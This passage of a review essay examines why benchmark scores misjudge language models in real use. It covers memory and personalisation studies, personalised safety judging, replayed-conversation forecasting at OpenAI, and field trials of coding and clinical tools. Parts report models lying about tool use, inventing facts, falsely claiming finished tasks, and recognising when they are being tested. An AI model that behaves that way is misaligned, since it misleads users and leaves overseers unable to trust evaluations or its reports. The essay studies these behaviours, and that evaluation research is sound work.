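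Ten users are enough for a fair estimate of the average, but not of the spread between users. If ten users' scores have a standard deviation of 5 and follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4 to 9.1. Developers seldom know either of the standard deviations in this example, and measuring how much scores vary between users requires real accounts or good imitations of them.

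### The same questions in 800 people's accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant logged in to their real account, pasted each of 13 prompts into a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the programming interface.

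Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or university subjects. On all nine, the answers varied more in users' accounts than offline, according to three measures of variety. When asked which companies the user might like, the model named Tesla 93% of the time offline but 35% of the time in users' accounts. It named Patagonia 91% of the time offline and 37% of the time in users' accounts.

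The other four prompts were benchmark questions, two from MMLU and two from ETHICS, a test of basic moral judgments. Answers to the MMLU questions again varied more in people's accounts. For one question, users collectively received all four possible answers.

The team also tried to imitate users offline by putting one of three things before the question: a random conversation from WildChat, conversations on a related subject, or a short description of a person. The descriptions produced the most varied recommendations, usually more varied than those in real accounts. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), a longer version of the paper, explains that the researchers made each description by joining a random profile to five random sentences about a person. One profile is of a mayor and one sentence is "I'm retired", so some of the descriptions may be implausible. Matching the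 variety in real accounts would not be enough either, because a simulation could name just as many companies but the wrong ones.

Finally, the researchers gave 514 MMLU questions to ten simulated users of each model. They did not repeat this with real users because of the cost. Scores ranged more widely across simulated users than across repeated offline runs, and Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any of its offline runs. Wang, Ho and Koyejo compared these ranges with a leaderboard on which the top two models were 0.6 points apart and the first and fifth were 3.7 points apart. They concluded that personalisation changes scores enough "to completely reorder model rankings".

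### How much of the difference is memory?

The study shows that a model can answer the same prompt differently in people's accounts. It is weaker evidence of how much benchmark scores would change, because the researchers hand-picked the four benchmark questions, choosing ones whose answers already varied offline to avoid questions the models would always get right. This made a difference easier to detect, but it means the results can't support conclusions about the average MMLU question.

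The accounts also differed from the programming interface in more than memory. The chat window adds the company's instructions, and may add tools and the person's location, so a request for five restaurants could produce different lists in Boston and Phoenix even for people with no stored history. The survey accepted people with no stored memories. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that scores differed between the chat window and the programming interface even with memory turned off. To isolate the effect of memory, each person would need to ask the same questions from the same account, several times with memory on and several times with it off.

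The study also had practical problems. The longer version reports that 1,606 people started the survey but only half finished, partly because some didn't want to log in. Participants had to turn memory on, even if they usually kept it off. The researchers checked some of the shared chats and found that in four of the 32 usable ones, the participant had asked the question in the middle of an earlier conversation, against the instructions. This could have added some variety, though probably not enough to explain the fall in Tesla's share.

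The evidence does not fully support the claim about rankings. Rankings change only when a context helps or harms some models more than others, and the experiment compared two models without testing whether the leaderboard's leaders would swap places. With 514 questions and a score near 80%, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a lead of 0.6 points was already unreliable without any effect from memory.

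Wang, Ho and Koyejo also report that, for GPT-4o mini, the simulated users with a conversation history received at least one answer on 23% of the questions that had not come up in ten offline runs. Some of these would have come up in ten more offline runs. If a model gives a particular answer 5% of the time, the chance that ten runs miss it and the next ten include it is

0.95¹⁰ × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.24

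The consistent drop in Gemini's scores is harder to explain by chance, but it may come from having any unrelated text before the question. A control with neutral text of the same length would help separate this effect from that of a user's history.

### Are personal answers better answers?

Recommendations can vary between users without being wrong. Someone who cycles to work and someone who restores old cars should probably hear about different companies, and a model that recommends Tesla to nearly everybody may serve both badly. The Tesla result therefore shows that offline tests misrepresent what users see, but not whether users are better or worse off than the tests suggest.

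*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took queries from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two answers from the same model, one written with access to facts about them and one without. The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use those facts. After removing unreliable responses, they had 821 judgments from 87 people.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without | No preference |
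|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it clearly improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Giving the models more information about the user brought no clear advantage, and pushing them to use it made their answers worse. The researchers had selected the queries for which memory changed the answer most, so the effect, good or bad, is probably smaller for ordinary queries. People's preferences were also somewhat unstable. When ten people judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

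The effect of memory depended on the model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory (48.1% to 36.5%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it (59.5% to 30.7%). These percentages are rough, since each combination of model and instruction had about 90 judgments on average. A difference like this could still change a ranking, because two models that are equally good without memory would no longer be equal with it.

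Automatic scoring could hide the problem, because language models acting as judges and other programs trained to predict preferences chose the answer with memory much more often than people did. *AlpsBench* (2026), a benchmark built on real dialogues, similarly found that memory systems improved some aspects of a model's answers but made the model rely too much on stored facts, for example by treating something hypothetical as true of the user.

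### Rewording and repetition

Models' answers vary even when the prompt is the only context. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 simple prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, clause order or the look of a picture but require the same skill. The researchers gave each prompt six times to each of 18 models, with no system prompt or tools.

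Most benchmarks report how often a single answer is right. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times out of 16. If a model gets c of the six runs right on a prompt, the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. This is 1 for six correct runs, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The score for a family is the product over its four prompts, so one mistake in 24 runs lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

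The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure (63.0% against 92.4%). A strict standard magnifies small differences like this. It is right for somebody who automates a task without checking the results, but too harsh for somebody who does check them.

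The two kinds of variation have different consequences for users. If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, all 16 would be right about 70% of the time. The actual figure was much higher because Astra's mistakes were concentrated on a few prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. Asking Astra one of these questions again would seldom help, but changing the question slightly might. Among the best 12 models, most families with any mistakes had them on only one of the four prompts. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts that it sometimes failed.

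These figures don't measure everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. People made mistakes too, answering 90.8% of the original prompts correctly. Each person had one attempt and saw no variants, so nobody knows how often a person would get 16 out of 16.

The ranking also depended on the effort setting, which in many models controls how much they reason before answering. At the highest effort, Astra scored 92.4% on the stricter measure and Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8%. At low effort, Neon led by 86.8% to 74.3%. "Low" doesn't mean the same thing at both companies, and Neon produced far more reasoning at that setting. But users and product designers choose among the settings on offer, so a benchmark that reports only results at the highest setting may lead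 them to the wrong model.

### When the same answer is safe for one person and not another

A benchmark can also misjudge an answer because the judge has no information about the person who asked. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three models to general questions about health and money. A language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without any user information and once with a user profile that a health or finance professional had invented.

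When the judge did not see a user's profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). When it did, the scores stayed about the same or rose slightly for users with few vulnerabilities, but fell to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, such as people with several health and money problems at once. Evaluating without profiles was therefore about right or a little too strict for the first group and too lenient for the second.

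Kempermann and colleagues tested whether a model would give safer advice if vulnerable users mentioned their circumstances, by adding one, three or five facts about the user to the question. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the score from a judge without the profile. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than choosing the facts users said they would mention, largely because the two lists were nearly the same.

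In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the method to real conversations. They used ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. For 5,657 of these, the person had revealed something relevant in an earlier conversation. A language model rated the answers with and without that information, and the researchers counted a conversation as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or less out of 7.

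Including the user's history raised the share of high-risk conversations by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country, for instance from 29.3% to 44.4% in India. About one in four conversations that had looked low-risk became high-risk. The ranking of topics by risk also changed. Fitness questions had been among the safest, with 28% to 38% of conversations high-risk depending on the country. With the user's history, that share rose to 55% to 68%, at least as high as for questions about symptoms. A safety team that ranked topics without the history would have placed fitness too low.

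Because the questions and histories came from the same people, this study preserved the natural link between them. Its weak point is the judge, because no clinician checked the ratings and nobody followed up on what happened to the users. Reading a list of illnesses may make the judge more cautious about any advice. Giving it a stranger's history would test this by showing whether the ratings fall by as much. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT had access to everything in the history when it answered. Random noise is a less likely explanation for the lower ratings, because about three times as many conversations moved down as up.

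In both studies, the models' answers stayed the same and only the judge's information changed. Giving the information to the model can change the answer. *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark about advice for students, found that all six models gave safer answers on average when they received the student's profile, though some improved much more than others. Testing a model without information about the user can therefore make it look safer than it is for some people, or less safe than it would be with that information.

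### Adaptive systems had the problem first

An HCI researcher could object that none of this is new. HCI has long studied adaptive systems, which change their behaviour according to what they infer about a user, and adaptable ones, which users adjust themselves. The handheld patient record that Kjeldskov and colleagues tested was slightly adaptive, since its screen changed when a nurse walked into another room. If HCI researchers could evaluate such systems, a chatbot differs from an app only in degree.

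In *User-centered evaluation of adaptive and adaptable systems*, Van Velsen, van der Geest and colleagues (2008) reviewed 63 evaluations, mostly of systems such as learning software, tourist guides and information databases. They noted that most traditional methods assume a system gives every user the same output, which is not true of personalised systems. They criticised how researchers had dealt with this problem, finding many questionnaires of doubtful quality and interviews reported without much depth.

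Fourteen of the studies compared a personalised system with a version that had the personal features removed. Critics had called this a false comparison, because a system designed around those features may be poor without them. This criticism has less force for chatbots, because people do use them with memory off, so both versions are real products. Critics also complained that most comparisons were too short for the system to learn much about its user, and this applies fully to chatbots. Weibelzahl, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Systems*, found that most of 43 published studies had failed to show any benefit from modelling the user. The result was similar when people judged answers written with and without memory.

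Weibelzahl proposed testing adaptive systems in layers, an approach that would suit chatbots with memory. Researchers would check separately whether the system has recorded the right facts, whether it draws the right conclusions from them, whether it chooses a sensible way to adapt, and whether the whole interaction goes better as a result. If a chatbot recommends a steakhouse to a vegetarian, these checks help show whether it never stored her diet or stored it but failed to use it.

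The objection is right that the difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to matter. The designers of an adaptive tourist guide choose what it responds to, such as a visitor's location and walking speed, so they can recruit people to cover the main combinations. A general-purpose model can respond to anything a user has typed, which leaves too many combinations to cover. HCI's methods therefore transfer well to a product with a defined purpose, such as a chatbot for hospital outpatients, even if it runs on a general-purpose model. They don't provide a single score for the model itself.

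### Reporting scores by context

A developer can still report useful results for a general-purpose model by scoring each tested context separately. If it also gives an overall average, it should state the weights, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the average fits their own mix of uses. Readers of the first invented example could then see that model A does better only when coding makes up more than 60% of use, and check whether their own share is that high.

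The report should include the spread between users as well as the average. If users' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, about one user in six gets a model that scores below 75. The developer could raise the average by improving the model only for people it already serves well, and this would be visible only in the spread. When scores vary with a known characteristic, such as a chronic illness, a separate score for that group is more useful than a standard deviation.

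Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five subjects, four kinds of user, three memory settings and two levels of effort make 120 contexts, and 100 questions in each would mean 12,000 answers per model. Computers can easily produce that many answers, but people have to write 120 believable contexts and check the marking. A small trial could first measure which factors change the scores, and especially which change the models' ranking. The full test could then vary only those factors.

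Simulated contexts are good enough for such a trial. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a personalised research assistant. Its makers paired each test question with simulated researchers of low, medium and high expertise, based on real researchers' publications. They treated the results as "necessary but insufficient" checks before a study with real users. Simulated profiles suit this role because they can show that a model treats experts and beginners differently, but not how many of its users are experts.

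A claim about a model's average performance requires weighting each context by how often it occurs. A hospital can get these weights by counting what its patients ask, while the developer of a general chatbot would have to sample contexts from its production traffic. Some claims don't need weights, such as that a model can give dangerous advice or that it beats another model in every context tested.

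## Evidence from deployment: replayed conversations and field trials

OpenAI researchers gave new models the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations and graded what the models wrote next. This test is much closer to everyday use than an ordinary benchmark, but it ends with the model's reply, so it can't show whether the reply helped anyone. Finding that out requires a field trial, in which people do their own work with or without a model.

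### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call OpenAI's method deployment simulation. It has five steps.

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with a released model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to those of the real product.
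3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Researchers settle on a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and a language model uses it to count how often that kind occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a tourist sends the old model three messages to plan an afternoon, then asks, "do we still have time for the museum?" The new model receives the conversation up to and including that question, with the old model's earlier replies. If the new model claims to have looked up the closing time but has not, the grader counts it as lying about tools.

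Because the sample is random, the average is weighted by use without anybody having to specify the weights, much as Brunswik would have wanted.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven concern harmful content, such as hate speech, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. All were uncommon, with rates for GPT-5.4 in real use ranging from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

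### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common with the next model. The researchers compared the simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's existing sets of hard prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). The gap is narrower when smaller changes are included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and the hard prompts in 16 (59%).

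Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremism. No model produced unsafe output on any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict whether the rate in real conversations would rise or fall, although it changed by a factor of 2.5 or more each time. Models can evidently handle every hard prompt on a topic safely and still fail occasionally in ordinary conversations.

Most of these comparisons cover releases whose outcomes OpenAI already knew. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release. It revised them after the release using a more realistic simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table gives some of the revised forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

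| Misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast of the rate of lying about tools was impressive, since that rate had tripled. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate was forecast to fall but rose, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have given an error of only about a factor of three.

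The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this assumption of no change, but the results didn't support it. The simulation's forecasts were better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). They were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it was steadier. The results for large changes are somewhat reassuring, because those changes matter most to a developer, but a developer can't tell beforehand which rates will change.

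The simulation also came closer than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirming their second hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later audited a simulated release of that model, they found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. If their audit reliably detects anything that occurs at least ten times, this rules out any new kind more frequent than about one reply in 35,000. One new kind of failure over three releases is modest support for the third prediction, that deployment reveals failures which earlier tests miss. The graders labelled only the model's last reply, so they could not detect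 failures that arise from how people use an answer.

### Where the errors came from

A simulation can go wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulated surroundings differ from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 reply again in its own conversations. Let A be the forecast, made with the previous model's conversations, B the rate when GPT-5.4 replies in its own conversations in the simulated surroundings, and C the actual rate. Then

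A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

where A/B is the error from using old conversations and B/C is the error from unfaithful surroundings. The two can cancel. If old conversations double the estimate and the surroundings halve it, the forecast is exactly right by luck.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind the real product, which they say they have since addressed.

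Tools are a more lasting difficulty because a web search may return different pages a month later, and a coding agent can make hundreds of calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore used another language model to simulate the tools in coding sessions recorded from OpenAI's employees. A judge, also a language model, saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so another judge might notice differences that this one missed.

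Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its logs, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. A newer public collection might give more accurate forecasts. WildChat is good enough for a rough warning, but not for choosing between similar models.

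### What a replay leaves out

A replay stops before the user's next turn, as do the next-reply tests that de Vries and colleagues criticised. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several further turns and found that this hardly improved their estimates of how often a reply contains misbehaviour. But testing whether users notice a wrong closing time would require the later turns.

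The sample also comes from people who were using the previous model. If a new model is the first that can plan a whole holiday, few of the old conversations will contain such requests. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more over time under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A forecast therefore depends on which weeks the researchers sample.

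The researchers excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample therefore omits conversations such as a patient's temporary chat about an embarrassing symptom or a tenant's questions about an uploaded lease.

Finally, the graders counted misbehaviour but did not record whether anyone was better off, so a model that gave honest, harmless but useless answers would score very well.

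### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Replayed conversations also contain few signs that they come from a test, because a real person wrote the messages for their own reasons. Such signs may affect how a language model responds, much as demand characteristics affect how people behave in experiments.

Williams and colleagues compared ordinary tests, real conversations and replayed conversations, using GPT-5.2 to write the replies in all three. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as a test or not. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each kind of ordinary test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, so at most about 14%. Most of the giveaways were crude, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real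 conversations misclassified as tests were mostly from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

These figures show what a model can recognise when asked. Without being asked, GPT-5.2 mentioned a possible test in its written reasoning for 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of tests for undesirable behaviour, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down, so unprompted recognition probably lies between the two sets of figures.

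*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts from tests and from public collections of real conversations. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. These scores are lower than OpenAI's percentages would imply, so how easily models recognise tests depends a good deal on which tests and conversations researchers compare.

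How lifelike a replayed conversation seems also depends on which model wrote the replies. In a smaller experiment, all six models tested rated real conversations as more lifelike when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies. Which model wrote them accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and the effect remained when another model rewrote up to the last nine messages. This complicates OpenAI's comparison, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and the mismatch could be a clue that the conversation is a replay.

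In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) divide such clues into those that come from the environment, such as a tool that returns an implausible result, and those that come from the task itself. To separate the two, they took coding sessions in which the institute's staff had used the agent Claude Code, summarised what each person had wanted, and reran the tasks in a simulation where a language model played the user and the tools.

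| | Ordinary task | Task invented for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Real environment | Staff's own sessions | None |
| Simulated environment | Staff's tasks, run again | Scenarios about AI safety research |

The two kinds of ordinary session differ only in the environment, and models could hardly tell them apart. The best model identified the simulated session 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. Models recognised the invented scenarios much more often, even though these used the same simulated environment, and their responses frequently mentioned that the situation was unusually sensitive.

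Developers can therefore remove many environmental clues by carefully imitating deployment, much as Kjeldskov and colleagues furnished a laboratory to resemble a hospital ward. Clues in the task itself are harder to remove when the test concerns a rare situation. Souly and colleagues point out that these clues matter less if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the model would be just as likely to treat them as a test there.

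Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make simulated tests more lifelike automatically. Before each simulated message, the model under test commented on drafts, and the simulator revised them. The researchers then showed the model a test transcript beside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. Four models chose the test 1% to 14% of the time without the revisions and 6% to 26% of the time with them. All of these rates are well below the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

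The revisions also made the tests less relevant to what they were meant to examine. GPT-5.5 behaved less worryingly in the revised tests, partly because the more realistic scenarios no longer contained the events that had triggered the worrying behavior. Anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that GPT-5.5 behaves better when it is less suspicious of being tested.

The fifth prediction was that a subject which recognises a test behaves differently. The evidence that subjects recognise tests is strong, but none of these four studies compared two versions of a task that differed only in whether they contained signs of a test. Li and colleagues cite experiments that altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. This is good evidence that recognition can affect behaviour, but it does not show how far off an ordinary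 benchmark score is.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

Model developers often cite programming as a strength of their systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested this with 16 programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects were old and averaged over a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

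The outcome was the relative change in the time needed:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

After adjustment for difficulty, jobs took 19% longer with AI than without it (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39%). At that rate, a job that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it.

Benchmark scores at the time were impressive, although no benchmark predicts how many hours AI will save. Experiments with set exercises had also found that programmers were 21% and 56% faster with AI. One exercise was to write a simple web server that had to pass tests the programmers could see. Experts in machine learning and economics who knew the details of the METR study predicted that AI would shorten the jobs by 38% and 39% respectively, and the programmers themselves predicted 24%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their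 time, so a survey of them would have wrongly shown a speedup when the timings showed a slowdown.

Becker and colleagues found signs that the setting explained part of the slowdown. The programmers knew their code too well to need much help, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In preliminary tests, agents working alone often got the main functionality right but left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the project's required style. Such work can pass automated tests even though a maintainer might reject it.

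Sixteen people are a small sample, and the programmers reported their own times. The adjustment also matters, because the unadjusted times were 34% longer for jobs with AI. The study's great strength is its randomisation, which rules out the possibility that people used AI on their harder jobs. That would be a serious worry if they had chosen when to use it.

### When people will not work without AI

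METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and the new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable for another reason.

Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back certain jobs for fear of having to do them unaided. One finished none of the jobs for which AI was forbidden. An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves nothing on six of them and three hours on each of the other four, so the true saving is

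12 / 40 = 30%

If she keeps three of the four most suitable jobs out of the study, the researchers see seven jobs and a saving of

3 / 28 ≈ 11%

Randomisation does not help, because the programmer removes the jobs before they are randomly assigned. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some programmers worked on one job while an agent worked on another, so they could not easily say how long either had taken.

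METR thinks it likely that AI sped people up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter studies with higher pay, set tasks, and randomising people instead of tasks. Set tasks would bring back the artificiality that the first study avoided, and randomising people would discourage anyone unwilling to give up AI altogether from taking part. As a tool becomes part of normal work, working without it becomes unnatural, so a realistic comparison group is harder to find.

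### A second opinion in Nairobi's clinics

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a new tool at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. The clinics are staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. AI Consult used GPT-4o to check the patient's record in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could ignore the advice.

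Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

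In the first month, however, treatment errors fell by only about 4% (confidence interval: a 3% rise to an 11% fall). Clinicians often left red signals unresolved. The tool replied slowly when many clinics used it at once, and some clinicians wrote up visits after the patient had collected the medicine. Penda made the software faster, appointed keen users to coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how they compared with one another. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal fell from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the tool ran without showing its signals.

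A clinic relying on GPT-4o's benchmark scores would have expected the same help in February as in March. The comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and the confidence intervals overlap, but the change in how clinicians responded makes the coaching a plausible cause of the difference. Penda had also chosen GPT-4o partly because it replied quickly, which a benchmark of medical knowledge does not measure.

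In the Oxford trial, members of the public got little benefit from GPT-4o, partly because they left out symptoms. At Penda, the model received a clinician's notes and test results, and a trained person read its advice, which may explain the better result.

It is less clear whether patients benefited. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said by phone that they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect this way.

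The doctors' ratings have weaknesses too. The doctors judged the written record, and a tool that asks for missing details may improve the notes more than the care. Judging by the figures, they found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, which suggests a strict standard. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. The effects were larger when language models rated the same kind of records. By GPT-4.1's ratings, treatment errors fell by 21.5%. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, so an independent replication would be valuable.

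### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

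Nobody was randomised, and much else changed at the company over those months. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for how output changed in the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. In an invented case, a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 36 after starting, while such colleagues go from 20 to 24. The estimated effect is

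(36 / 20) / (24 / 20) = 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5

With this method, He and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.5 times by April 2026. The rest of the doubling occurred for everyone at once, and they could not tell how much of it came from AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers argue that these understate an effect that grows with use. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The developers who took up AI most eagerly might also have improved anyway.

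Three new Claude models came out during the period, and developers regarded two of them, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, as big advances. Output did not rise detectably more among AI users than among non-users after any of the three releases, although benchmark results would have led one to expect a jump. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release and non-users may also have benefited, for instance from AI that reviewed their code.

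With more code to review, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that measure wouldn't detect code that works today and is hard to maintain. A benchmark that scores one change at a time cannot detect a growing backlog of changes awaiting review.

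The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the smaller figure was statistically uncertain. This difference may help explain why the study's results differed from those of METR's first trial, in which experienced people worked on old projects. The studies of mobile devices conflicted for a similar reason.

### Trials that finish after the next model is out

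Field trials are slow compared with the release of new models.

| Study | Main AI used | Data from | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | January to April 2025 | July 2025 |
| METR follow-up | Coding tools of late 2025 | August 2025 onwards | February 2026 |
| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code | January 2024 to April 2026 | July 2026 |

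Korom and colleagues noted that more capable models than GPT-4o had become available by the time they published. Cost is a smaller obstacle than this delay. The programmers in METR's first study spent roughly 490 hours on their tasks, which at $150 an hour comes to about $74,000, not counting the researchers' time. A company can easily afford that for an important product, but not for every new version of every model.

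Shorter trials would help only up to a point. He and colleagues argue that a short study would measure only the initial gain of about 12% and miss the later gains as developers use AI more. Their monthly estimates, however, show a gain of 32% three months after a developer started and 27% after six. A three-month trial might therefore have measured the effect on output fairly well, but the company needed ten months to reach its target and changed how it reviewed code during that time.

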